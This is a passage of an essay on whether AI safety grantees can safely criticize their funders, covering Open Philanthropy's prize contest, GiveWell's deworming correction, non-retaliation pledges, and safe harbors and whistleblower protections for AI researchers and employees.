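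Alexander's argument matters more to a grantee who fears for her next grant, because the people who decide on it are more likely to take specific criticism personally. Mowshowitz may still be right about the movement's leaders, who have more to lose if its basic assumptions are wrong. According to the anonymous 2023 critique, both specific criticism and criticism of basic assumptions are dangerous to make.

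The rules discouraged some of the criticism that Alexander thought would sting. Vaintrob and colleagues cautioned entrants against criticizing a specific person's actions or questioning their motives, especially without asking them first. They reasonably wanted to prevent personal attacks, but if a program officer has wasted $5 million, it's hard to explain how without discussing what he did.

The judges rewarded both kinds of criticism. Sempere's review of about $200 million in grants and Michael Nielsen's broad critique of effective altruism each won $5,000. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Biological Anchors, the forecast that Yudkowsky had attacked. An anonymous author won $5,000 for a long list of failings at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which helped run the contest and employed some of the judges. Mowshowitz's complaint about the contest won $1,000, although many of the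 judges disagreed with it. Sempere also won $1,000 for a criticism he had shared privately with the organization concerned. The judges encouraged him to publish it if the organization hadn't dealt with its main claims within 12 months.

A panel that disliked criticism could easily have passed over these entries, so the awards are better evidence of tolerance than the rules were. But they are evidence about the panel, and don't show how Open Philanthropy's grantmakers would treat Sempere or Lin if they applied for money. Open Philanthropy's chief of staff was one of the judges, but Open Philanthropy didn't pay for the prizes. The Centre for Effective Altruism couldn't have punished its anonymous critic without first identifying them.

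Although the contest had 341 entries and a very broad question, none of the prizes went to an essay about where the prize money came from. One entrant argued that effective altruists had a conflict of interest over Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and one of the movement's biggest donors. The essay won nothing, though one judge later recommended it for highlighting an important risk, without accepting all of its claims. FTX collapsed about a month after the judges announced the results, which made this look like the most important criticism of the contest's funding. There is no sign that the judges were protecting a donor.

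### What the prizes cost the funder

The AI Worldviews Contest was cheap for Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records the $225,000 among its grants. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a 2022 tournament in which forecasters and experts debated the risk of human extinction. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the organization's AI worldview.

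The prizes totaled $300,000, about 0.2 percent of the $168 million that Open Philanthropy committed to its AI work the following year. Even if it committed only a quarter as much in 2023, the prizes were less than 1 percent of that year's commitments. In December 2022, it had recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute's future work, 21 times the prize total.

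The prizes were too small to offset the risk of entering for a grantee who feared losing funding. The $225,000 in prizes came to about $1,700 for each of the 135 entries. If an entrant with a $100,000 grant due for renewal thought her essay would cut her chance of renewal by two percentage points, her expected loss would be $2,000, more than the average entry won.

Even a small prize can be informative, because a funder that holds a contest also risks embarrassment. Suppose the boost to a funder's reputation from holding a contest is worth $500,000, the prize is $50,000, and the winning essay would show that the funder's leaders backed a friend's failing project. A tolerant funder doesn't mind the publicity, so it comes out $450,000 ahead. An intolerant funder would pay $2 million to avoid the embarrassment, so it doesn't hold the contest. If the prize were $1 million, the contest would no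 longer distinguish the two, because the tolerant funder wouldn't hold it either.

The result is different if the funder can choose a harmless winner. Suppose publicizing an essay about AI forecasts would bother the intolerant funder only as much as losing $100,000. The $50,000 prize brings its total cost to $150,000, and it gladly holds the contest. Grantees should therefore look more at what the winners wrote than at how much they received.

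Open Philanthropy's winning essays were somewhere between these cases. If they were right, much of its spending on AI safety had rested on exaggerated fears, and a proud funder might not want to publicize that. But the essays disputed an opinion that many of Open Philanthropy's critics already disputed, some of them with its funding, and they didn't accuse any of its staff of making a bad grant.

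### Paying grantees who change the funder's mind

A reader of Levine's guidance suggested prizes that would be harder for a funder to control. The funder would give a small but more than symbolic amount of extra money to the grantees who had most changed its mind, and explain why. It would also keep a page listing these awards and send it to prospective grantees. The reader said he would trust a funder that could point to an organization it had once supported for six months just because that organization was the only one to tell it about a big mistake.

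Under this scheme, a grantee with money to lose chooses what to criticize. Other grantees could also check whether the people on the list had kept their funding. The funder could still fill the list with trivial corrections, and the reader himself foresaw that grantees might perform for the prize, such as by saving up criticisms until they looked impressive or by exaggerating them.

Open Philanthropy replied that it often wanted smaller feedback and that getting such rewards right could take a fair amount of work. He answered that rewarding people for big changes would influence the small conversations too. The staff were probably right about the work, but their reply offered little help to a grantee with a serious complaint.

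The $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute came fairly close to the reader's idea, since Open Philanthropy paid an existing grantee for challenging its views and publicly said why. But the grantee challenged Open Philanthropy's opinions about AI, and Schukraft didn't report that this had changed any decision.

### Criticism that the funder did not ask for

In the AI Worldviews Contest, Open Philanthropy's staff read essays that doubted AI is dangerous, awarded prizes to the best ones and directed their own readers to them. A grantee who shares those doubts may reasonably infer that the staff wouldn't hold it against her if she wrote a careful essay of this kind.

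A prize contest is much better evidence of how a grantmaker will treat contest entries than of how it will treat an unprompted essay arguing that a particular officer made a bad grant. Contest judges expect to read disagreement on a subject they have chosen, and their organization gets credit for asking. An unprompted essay may surprise the officer in the week before a board meeting, and he will get no credit for being criticized.

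Suppose an intolerant funder would retaliate against one contest entry in 50, but against half of all unprompted essays about its grants. As in the earlier example, the grantee gains 1 by speaking and loses 10 if she loses her grant. She should enter the contest even if she is certain that the funder is intolerant, because she would lose only 0.2 on average from retaliation. But even if she is 75 percent confident that the funder is tolerant, she should not publish an unprompted essay, because her average loss from retaliation would be 1.25, which is more than she gains by speaking. A funder could therefore receive 135 contest entries from people who are all afraid to criticize its grants unprompted.

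After the Future Fund shut down, some people close to Open Philanthropy thought its dominance still discouraged disagreement. Open Philanthropy's staff proposed steps to make EA Funds more clearly independent, which EA Funds hoped would, among other things, make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

A funder that wanted a contest to reassure grantees that it tolerates criticism could ask entrants which of its recent grants was the worst. It could also let outsiders choose the winners, promise in advance to publish the winning essays, and encourage its grantees to enter under their own names. A funder that was intolerant of criticism would find this much more unpleasant than a contest about forecasts. A year or two later, grantees could check whether the winners who depended on the funder had kept their grants.

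## Public changes of mind credited to critics

A funder can pay for a criticism without accepting it. Open Philanthropy gave contest prizes to essays that, by its own account, hadn't changed its judges' views very much. It would have conceded far more by announcing that a critic was right and its staff wrong, and that it was moving money as a result.

### The four parts of a credited update

A *credited update* is a funder's public statement that it changed a view or decision because of a critic it names. A complete one also gives the old view, the new view and a decision that came out differently. For example, a funder might write that it had expected a $4 million fellowship to bring new people into AI safety, but that a grantee, identified by name, showed that most of the fellows already worked in the field. The funder might then say that it now thinks the fellowship adds little and is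 cutting the renewal to $1 million.

A funder that dislikes correction would find every part of this unpleasant. Stating the old view shows how wrong the staff were and lets colleagues work out who approved the grant. Stating the new view gives other critics something to quote if the funder returns to the old one. Cutting the renewal takes $3 million from a program that a staff member championed. Naming the critic raises her standing, and if the funder refuses her next proposal, people will remember the announcement and ask why. In Fearon's terms, the embarrassment is a sunk cost, and naming the critic ties the funder's hands.

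Each part also has a cheap imitation.

| Part | Cheap imitation | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's name | Thanking a friend or an ally | Whether she needed the funder's money, and whether she kept it |
| The old view | Admitting a small error, or one by people who have left | Whether the funder had published the view, and how much money depended on it |
| The new view | Promising to think harder about the subject | Whether the new view would have changed past grants |
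| The changed decision | Changing the view but no grant, or crediting a critic for a cut the funder already wanted | The next round of grants, and who lost money |

Outsiders will have the most trouble recognizing when a funder credits a critic for a cut it already wanted to make. If a donor has grown tired of a program, the donor's staff can thank someone who criticized the program and close it without feeling dishonest. The announcement would contain all four parts, but the donor would give up nothing it wanted to keep.

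How much a public change of mind should reassure a grantee depends on its details. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 percent of tolerant funders and 3 percent of intolerant ones would publish a complete update about a serious mistake. A grantee who is 60 percent confident that her funder is tolerant should become 88 percent confident after reading such an update, which is enough for her to speak in the earlier example. If 40 percent of tolerant funders and 30 percent of intolerant ones would thank a friend for catching a small mistake, reading that should raise her confidence only to 67 percent.

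If her funder has never published a complete update, her confidence should fall only to about 57 percent, because funders who tolerate criticism have good reasons not to publish one. The criticism they receive may be wrong, the critic may prefer to stay anonymous, and most changes of mind have several causes.

### GiveWell's correction of its deworming estimate

GiveWell works on global health, not AI safety, but it has published an update with nearly all of these parts. The update concerned deworming programs, which give cheap pills to many children without testing each one. GiveWell supported them mainly because dewormed children might earn more as adults. Its main evidence was a trial in Kenya whose researchers surveyed the participants again about 10, 15 and 20 years later. GiveWell was skeptical of the size of the effect and cut it from roughly 10 percent of income to 1.4 percent, but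 it assumed that this smaller effect would last 40 years without shrinking.

In July 2022, Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how much charities improve people's wellbeing, questioned that assumption in *Deworming and decay*. They noted that the effect in the Kenyan data had shrunk from one survey to the next by around 12 percent a year, a rate that would halve it in less than six years. They calculated that the total economic benefit was 60 percent smaller than GiveWell thought.

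Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, replied that there was some evidence that deworming's effect declines over time and that GiveWell hadn't given the issue enough weight. He also thought the critics had mistakenly started the decline from GiveWell's average effect across the three surveys, since an effect that declines must start above its average. Using the first survey would have roughly doubled their starting value. Cohen also doubted that the decline was certain enough to deserve full weight, and said that GiveWell would discount a smaller effect less severely. He expected to lower the estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10 to 30 percent. Had GiveWell done this in 2019, he wrote, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million.

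The critics also published a credited update of their own. In February 2023, McGuire added a note to the critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that the Happier Lives Institute now accepted Cohen's starting value as reasonable, and with it a reduction of 10 to 30 percent instead of 60 to 70.

By then, GiveWell had named the three authors in its contest announcement and given their institute $20,000, partly because their work had helped inspire the contest. The payment was at most 1 percent of the money GiveWell thought their point would have redirected.

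Cohen made the final correction in 2023, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*. He credited the Happier Lives Institute at the top and explained both the old method and the new one. The benefits total 0.115 in the units of GiveWell's model if the effect stays constant, and 0.093, or 19 percent less, if it declines in the way he thought most plausible. He weighted the two possibilities equally, so the estimate fell by about 10 percent, the low end of the range he had forecast.

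Cohen called that weight of one half "highly subjective", listed reasons for and against it and linked to his spreadsheets, so critics could try a different weight. A grudging funder could have picked a lower one to concede less. One critic welcomed the update but thought that further research on similar programs would lead to different results. GiveWell also admitted that it had misclassified one of the ten studies it had used to judge whether such effects usually fade, and it corrected the page.

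### What GiveWell did afterwards

When readers asked what the correction would change, Miranda Kaplan, who worked on GiveWell's communications, said that GiveWell's overall view of deworming was much the same and that in most places the correction wasn't large enough to affect a funding decision. She gave Lagos state in Nigeria as an example of a place where it might. Deworming's estimated cost-effectiveness there fell from 9.9 to 8.9 times that of giving people cash, but it had already been just below GiveWell's bar of 10.

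GiveWell then stopped renewing its support for Lagos. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024) explains a $4.4 million grant, paid by Open Philanthropy, that extended deworming in four other Nigerian states and elsewhere. GiveWell said it left Lagos out because Lagos had fewer worms than those states and relatively high costs. It didn't mention the Happier Lives Institute or the decay in benefits. The correction may have helped push Lagos below GiveWell's funding bar, or GiveWell may have dropped Lagos only for the reasons it gave. Outsiders can't tell which, even though GiveWell published its reasoning and estimates.

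Later in 2022, GiveWell removed four deworming programs from its list of top charities, but the critique may not have been the reason. According to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, GiveWell still considered deworming highly cost-effective but thought it too uncertain for the list. Evidence Action, the charity behind one of the programs, quoted GiveWell as saying its opinion of deworming's cost-effectiveness hadn't changed. Writing about a May 2025 grant, GiveWell (2025) said it intended to spend less on deworming over time because repeated treatment had left fewer worms to treat and these small grants took too much staff time.

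GiveWell also keeps a public list of its mistakes, which as of November 2025 didn't include its original assumption about the decay in deworming's benefits. The list is meant for preventable errors that may have affected decisions and that led to meaningful changes. GiveWell may have seen the assumption as a reasonable judgment that it later revised, but the list does include a spreadsheet error involving only $100,000.

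The spreadsheet error may interest a nervous grantee more than the deworming critique, because a grantee with money at stake reported it and outsiders can follow what happened to its grants. In 2018, GiveWell counted one funding gap twice and recommended $10.4 million instead of $10.3 million for Deworm the World, Evidence Action's program. Deworm the World pointed out the mistake, although it stood to lose $100,000. GiveWell credited the program by name and was still funding it in 2025. But reporting an error in its own favor makes a grantee look honest and hardly embarrasses the funder, so GiveWell had little reason to punish Deworm the World.

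Other entries on the list disclose more but don't credit a specific critic. GiveWell wrote that "external experts" had warned it that it might be too optimistic about how long mosquito nets last. It also described how its founders had promoted it online in 2007 while hiding who they were, and how its board had penalized them. GiveWell can evidently tolerate some embarrassment, but these entries don't show what happened to any particular critic.

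The deworming case is good evidence that GiveWell will accept a technical correction from fellow researchers and credit them for it. A funder that couldn't tolerate criticism would seldom pay critics and then publish a long account of what they got right. But, as with the contest entries, GiveWell lost little by conceding, because it didn't have to close a favorite program or admit that anyone had acted badly. The case therefore offers little reassurance to an AI safety grantee who wants to say that her program officer favors his friends, since even GiveWell might respond differently to that kind of criticism.

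### Karnofsky's change of mind about AI

Open Philanthropy's best-known account of a change of mind is *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, by its co-founder Karnofsky (2016). He described how he had come to take the dangers of AI seriously, to respect the effective altruism community and to think better of projects that offer little feedback along the way. He published a longer version as Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

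In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI, arguing that advanced AI might work as a tool that people consult rather than as an agent that pursues goals. He also noted that few recognized experts supported MIRI, and guessed that the experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to write down. Because he had published these views, he couldn't later pretend to have been less skeptical.

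Karnofsky then found that the counterarguments to MIRI's concerns didn't seem to exist. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on AI and got the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in those concerns but had no definite reasons to reject them. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky thought made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule the book, but it attracted a great deal of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that getting an AI's values right was a real problem. Nobody in the field seemed to be using Karnofsky's argument about tools. Reports from a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico convinced him that no established field had the expertise he had been deferring to.

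The decisions that followed were much larger than those in the deworming case. Open Philanthropy funded research proposals on AI risk in 2015 and began to support the growth of the effective altruism community. Karnofsky wrote that his shift from skeptic to advocate was a major factor in both decisions. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, the year of the essay.

He was less definite about whom to credit. He named MIRI, Bostrom and Russell, and said that the reasoning of Carl Shulman, an early member of the community, had particularly impressed him. But he attributed most of the change to how people had received Bostrom's book. This account is probably accurate. However, it doesn't credit any one critic with refuting him, which is the detail that would tell a grantee most about how Open Philanthropy treats its critics.

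The people Karnofsky named were also becoming his allies. They had wanted him to take AI risk seriously, and by 2016 he did, so praising them was easier than it would have been in 2012. He disclosed that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had close ties to the community and was leading Open Philanthropy's grants to it. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had influenced him, but that the effect was relatively minor. Readers may suspect it mattered more, though a funder intent on looking impartial probably wouldn't have mentioned it.

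A grantee in 2016 could reasonably have inferred from the essay that Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, was able to abandon a position he had defended in public, but not how he would treat someone who attacked his new position. He said he valued critics who questioned the whole aim of doing as much good as possible, but he thought critics who shared it were useful in a way that others weren't. Anonymous critics complained in 2023 about much the same preference. Karnofsky left in 2024, so the essay is even weaker evidence about the people who decide on grants now.

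### Published lessons and missing explanations

Open Philanthropy filed Karnofsky's essay under "Notable Lessons", a category on its website. Ten days after publishing it, the organization announced that from September 2016 it would no longer explain grants in depth by default, though it would still do so for some. Until then, according to its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*, it had published an in-depth explanation of most grants. The change made lessons of this kind harder to verify, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a funder's old view was behind an unexplained grant or whether its new view altered the next one.

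A more recent revision concerns global health. In 2022, Coefficient Giving found that its method made the same grants look 18 percent more cost-effective than GiveWell's did. In 2025, it compared a new set of grants and put the difference at 11 percent. Readers can see both figures, but the change came from Coefficient Giving's own comparison, so it isn't evidence of how the funder treats people who correct it.

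AI safety funders have a harder time than GiveWell showing that critics have changed their minds, because they rarely have a figure like 9.9 that a critic can persuade them to lower to 8.9. A program officer may fund a research group because its leader seems unusually thoughtful. If a critic later persuades him that she isn't, he has no estimate to revise, and announcing the change would humiliate her. Even funders who tolerate criticism can't decently publish every such change.

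AI safety grantmakers could put more of their expectations in writing before anyone criticizes them, as GiveWell does by attaching forecasts to its grants. In 2024, GiveWell gave a 70 percent chance that it would renew support for four Nigerian states in its next round. An AI safety funder could write that it expects 20 of a program's 30 graduates to be working in the field after a year. If a grantee then showed that only six were, the funder would find it harder to claim that it had never expected more. It could also more easily credit the grantee with a specific correction.

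### Leaders who share the criticism they have received

Even a funder with nothing to retract can tell grantees what its critics have said. Levine's guidance encouraged Open Philanthropy's officers to do this in conversation, and researchers have tested the same practice among managers.

Coutifaris and Grant (2021), in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, compared how two practices by leaders affect a team's *psychological safety*, its members' sense that they can speak up or admit mistakes without suffering for it. A leader can seek feedback by asking people for criticism, or share feedback by openly discussing criticisms and suggestions the leader has already received.

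In the first study, board members rated top management teams as psychologically safer when the chief executive sought feedback more or shared it more. Each practice predicted the ratings separately from the other, but this could be because open people do both and also run safer teams. The second study, a field experiment, addressed this problem by randomly assigning leaders to seek feedback or to share it. A year later, sharing feedback had increased psychological safety, but seeking it had not. The paper's abstract doesn't give the number of leaders, the survey scales or the size of the effects, so it doesn't show whether the improvement was large enough to change what people dared to say.

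Two years after the experiment, Coutifaris and Grant interviewed leaders and employees about why the two practices had turned out so differently. Leaders who asked for feedback made themselves vulnerable at first, but some then became defensive or didn't act on what they heard, and the openness faded. Leaders who shared criticism they had received in the past publicly committed to keep doing so, and their employees began to talk about their own shortcomings in return. These leaders then got feedback they could act on, and their teams held them accountable and kept the practice going. Sharing criticism didn't damage the leaders' reputations for competence.

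These interviews suggest one reason funders' invitations produce so little criticism. A grantee who responds to an invitation takes the first risk, and if she hears nothing back, she has no reason to take another. A program officer takes the first risk himself if he begins a call by saying that two grantees found his last review careless and explaining what he has changed since.

But the experiment doesn't show that sharing criticism is a reliable signal of tolerance. The researchers chose at random which leaders would share it, so those leaders were on average no more tolerant beforehand than the rest. Their teams felt safer either because sharing made the leaders behave better or because it made them look better than they were. The interviews support the first explanation, since employees described lasting changes in what their teams did. A funder can therefore use the practice to become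 more tolerant, but a grantee who sees it for the first time should wait to see whether the funder's behavior changes.

Grantees also differ from these teams in ways that probably weaken the effect. Members of a team can watch how their leader treats a colleague who speaks up. A grantee may never meet her program officer's other grantees, and they are competing with her for the same money. If she admits a weakness in return for the officer's candor, as the employees did, she may hurt her chance of renewal even if he welcomes every criticism of himself. A funder could reduce these problems by making criticism of itself public, for example by publishing the harshest comments from its anonymous grantee survey along with its responses. All grantees could then see how the funder responds to criticism, and none would have to admit a weakness in return.

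### Feeling safer after ordinary attention

People can also come to feel safer without hearing criticism discussed. For *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) ran a randomized trial in a global healthcare company, encouraging managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings with their employees and varying what the meetings were about. Meetings about the employee's psychological needs increased psychological safety, while meetings about getting tasks done helped only in teams where safety was already moderate. The meetings also led employees to rate their teams as more innovative and their leaders more highly.

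The trial took place at Sandoz, then a division of the drug company Novartis. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety* reports more than 1,000 teams and 7,000 people, while Castro and colleagues report data from over 500 teams and 4,300 employees. The managers received little training. They got regular emails for six weeks about holding the meetings, and the two groups' emails differed only in an attachment with advice on running the meetings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety*. The researchers compared both groups with a control group on two statements from the company's regular survey: "Different perspectives are valued in my team" and "I feel safe sharing feedback with colleagues."

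Neither statement covers whether an employee could safely criticize the manager who decides on her promotion. The trial measured how people felt, and the researchers had produced the feeling with a few emails and a page of advice. An intolerant funder could do the same with almost no effort. If a program officer starts calling a grantee every month to ask how she is doing, she will probably feel more comfortable with him, and she may find it easier to raise small problems. But publishing a criticism of him is as dangerous as it was before, unless he has also become less likely to mark down her next proposal.

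## Non-retaliation pledges and other commitments

A funder could promise that its staff won't mark down a critic's next proposal. The promise would constrain the funder only if people found out when staff broke it, which depends on how precisely the funder words the promise and who can see the funder's files.

### What a pledge would have to specify

Suppose a funder announces that it never punishes critics. A grantee then publishes an essay arguing that the funder wasted $5 million on one grant, and the funder renews her own grant for one year instead of the usual three. Staff can reply that they did renew it, that the donor chose the length, or that her essay was unfair. The announcement allows all of these replies because it doesn't specify which acts it protects, what counts as retaliation, who decides, or what happens after a breach.

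A more useful pledge might promise that nobody will lose money, access or a good reference for criticizing the funder, its staff, its donors or companies its leaders have ties to, in public or in private. An outside reviewer with access to the funder's files would judge complaints. If she found retaliation, different staff would reassess the critic's proposal, the funder would pay the critic's salary in the meantime, and the reviewer would publish her finding.

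Even this wording leaves it unclear how the funder should treat criticism that contains mistakes. If the pledge protected only accurate criticism, a funder could get around it by finding one wrong date in a long essay. But protecting every mistake would excuse careless work. The funder might therefore promise to penalize a mistake no more than it would in an essay about someone else.

Whether a non-retaliation pledge should cover rude criticism is also a difficult question. In 2023, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders replied to the anonymous critics of effective altruism, and a reader wrote a point-by-point paraphrase of what they took the reply to mean, including "trust me anyway". The forum's moderators, who had warned the reader before, banned the reader for a month for attributing insulting statements to him. A forum can reasonably require politeness, but a funder that protected only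 polite criticism would have to decide whether attacks on itself were polite enough.

Program staff can't bind a donor, so the donor would have to sign the pledge too. Donors who want to keep control of their own giving, as Moskovitz does, may refuse.

### What funders have promised so far

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a non-retaliation pledge. Its *Contact Us* page says that staff "greatly value honest, critical feedback" and links to a form that people can fill in anonymously. Concerns about ethical or professional misconduct go to EthicsPoint, an independent reporting service, and only staff who weren't involved in the matter review the reports. The page includes no promise about a critic's later grants. No pledge from another AI safety funder has come to light either, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund could have one in a less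 prominent policy.

Open Philanthropy came closest to a non-retaliation pledge in its 2023 reply to the anonymous critics. Its author wrote that staff try to judge applicants by their past work and proposals, without penalizing them for beliefs the staff don't share. He thought applicants were much more likely to be refused for a lack of suitable work or proposals than for an unwelcome opinion. This may well be true, but he described only what staff try to do about disagreement, and he gave critics no way to check it.

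Some large foundations outside AI safety have made firmer promises, mostly to people who report wrongdoing. The fullest is the California Wellness Foundation's *Non-Retaliation Policy / Whistleblower Policy*, which explicitly protects grantees. The Packard Foundation's *Whistleblower Policy* (2024) also covers grantees and promises that a report made in good faith will carry "no risk of retribution". The National Lottery Heritage Fund, a British public funder, assures applicants in *Making a complaint* that complaining won't affect their chances of a future grant. UnLtd, another British funder, gives a similar assurance in its *Complaints Policy*.

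| Funder | What grantees can raise | Who handles it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Wellness Foundation | Suspected lawbreaking, harassment, conflicts of interest, and concerns about its controls or operating policies | Its outside lawyer | Corrective action for anyone who suffered retaliation |
| Packard Foundation | Breaches of law, policy or ethics, and accounting problems | Senior staff, with the board's chairman if the complaint involves the chief executive | Serious discipline for staff who retaliate |
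| National Lottery Heritage Fund | Poor service and mishandled applications | Staff, then the chief executive, then an independent reviewer | Recommendations, but no reversal of a funding decision by the reviewer |

None of these policies clearly protects a grantee who publishes an essay attacking her funder's judgment. She might argue that her essay expresses a concern about the California foundation's operating policies, but the foundation intended its policy for reports of misconduct and reserves the right to amend it at any time. The Heritage Fund excludes disagreements with its published policies from its complaints procedure and directs them to customer services.

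Grantees should also check whom a promise covers. The MacArthur Foundation's *Reporting Illegal or Unethical Conduct* invites grantees to report impropriety, but its clause against retaliation mentions only employees. The BHP Foundation's *Minimum Requirements* (2024) requires a broader promise from grantees themselves, who must run a grievance procedure with "a clear commitment to non-retaliation" for the people who use it.

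### Why outsiders would seldom catch a breach

Grantmakers reject many applications and seldom fully explain why, so one critic's rejection can't show that a pledge was broken. One participant in a forum discussion of Open Philanthropy imagined a staff member who silently holds a grudge over an upsetting post and later doesn't fund its author, who would never find out.

Watching what happens to a group of critics helps less than one might expect. Suppose ten critics apply for renewal, the funder normally refuses 20 percent of such applications, and retaliation would raise the rate to 40 percent. The probability of exactly four refusals is then

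10! / (4! × 6!) × 0.2⁴ × 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.088 without retaliation

10! / (4! × 6!) × 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.251 with retaliation

Four refusals are therefore only about 2.8 times as likely if the funder retaliates as if it doesn't. A grantee who was 60 percent confident that the funder was tolerant should now be about 35 percent confident. That is a good reason for her to keep quiet, but not to accuse the funder in public, because a funder that never retaliates would still refuse four or more of the ten about 12 percent of the time. If eight such funders each had ten critics, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one of them refused four or more.

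Retaliation can also go unnoticed by chance. A funder that refused critics at the 40 percent rate would still refuse two or fewer of the ten about 17 percent of the time, and its record would then look normal.

The calculation also assumes that outsiders know the normal refusal rate for proposals like the critics'. If the critics' plans were riskier than most, so that a fair funder would refuse 30 percent of them, four refusals would be only about 1.25 times as likely under retaliation as under fair review. A larger group would give clearer evidence. At the original rates, 20 refusals among 50 critics would be almost 190 times as likely under retaliation. But few AI safety funders are likely to have 50 grantees who have publicly attacked them, and outsiders don't see who applied.

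### What a pledge can do anyway

Proof of retaliation is more likely to come from inside the funder than from counting refusals. An officer might write to a colleague that he doesn't want to reward "that essay", and the message might leak or an employee might describe it after leaving. A funder that had never promised anything could call this one person's lapse, but a funder that had publicly pledged not to retaliate would have broken its word, and other grantees and donors would have a definite standard to hold it to.

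A pledge also helps honest staff object to retaliation. If a senior colleague asks whether they really want to renew a grant to someone so hostile, a junior officer can say that the policy doesn't allow them to consider that, instead of having to suggest that he is being vindictive. This would be easier still at a foundation that threatens to discipline staff who retaliate, as Packard does.

Like Levine's pointed questions, a pledge could also encourage a grantee to speak without changing her opinion of the funder. In the earlier example, she needed to be 80 percent confident that the funder was tolerant. If a pledge cut the chance that an intolerant funder would retaliate from 50 percent to 25, she would need to be only 60 percent confident.

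A non-retaliation pledge does little to stop a grant officer who doesn't notice that he is retaliating. Staff may also learn not to mention a critic's essay in their messages, which would make the remaining retaliation harder to prove.

### Tenure, safe harbors and whistleblower law

Professors with tenure can criticize their university with little fear for their jobs, but *Incentives in Academics* (Carmichael, 1988) explains tenure as the answer to a hiring problem. Universities depend on the members of each department to hire the best candidates, and tenure lets them do so without risking their own jobs. Without that protection, a 2010 Volokh Conspiracy post titled *Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection* argued, professors would make sure to hire incompetent people, because hiring someone better would endanger their own positions.

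AI safety funders can have the same problem. A grant officer assessing a new laboratory may ask researchers at an older one, who compete with it for money. If they could lose their next renewal by praising the newcomer, they have a reason to find fault with it. Carmichael thought his results extended to other organizations whose members help make such decisions. His argument supports secure funding for people whose judgment a funder relies on, though not necessarily for every grantee.

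Tenure covers few people, and junior academics spend years without it while the colleagues they might criticize are judging them. Another major drawback is that a university can't easily remove a tenured professor who stops doing useful work. Carmichael also found his analysis consistent with universities closing whole departments when money runs short, which doesn't single out the professor who hired a star or criticized the dean. Good Ventures' withdrawal from whole areas was easier to defend against a charge of retaliation for a similar reason, but that didn't help those who lost their funding.

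Outside researchers who test AI systems for dangerous flaws are closer to grantees, because an AI company can cut off the access they need for their work. In 2024, leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this testing, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues that uncertainty about how companies would react gave researchers a reason to study milder problems. They proposed that companies promise two protections:

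- Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not take legal action over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing flaws.
- Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Trusted universities or nonprofits could decide who qualified, or the company could offer a transparent appeal.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support that March, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Companies adopted only parts of the idea. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that OpenAI extended its existing protections to some safety research after seeing an early draft, while Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported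 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organizations with security researchers, launched a standard safe harbor for AI testing. Organizations that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to exempt it from some of their terms of service and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. Adoption is voluntary, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne's announcement named customers, including Anthropic, but no organization that had adopted the standard.

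A funder's pledge would have the same weakness as Meta's and Anthropic's policies if the funder's own staff decided which critics had acted in good faith. It would also be harder to enforce than a safe harbor. A researcher knows when a company has closed her account or sued her, but a critic whose grant isn't renewed gets the same letter as other unsuccessful applicants, so she may not be able to tell whether the funder retaliated.

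Employees of AI companies have gained stronger rights. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to forbid or punish criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. The letter was not binding, but *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes SB 53's protections as a response to concerns raised by employees of such companies.

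California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* on September 29, 2025. The law bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against covered employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or internal compliance officers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Booth explained that a catastrophic risk is one that endangers 50 lives or could cause $1 billion in damage.

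The law also requires companies to let covered employees report anonymously and to send monthly updates on any investigation to the person who reported, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover attorney's fees, according to the bill's digest, as reproduced by CalMatters. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel for employees but thought the protections fell short.

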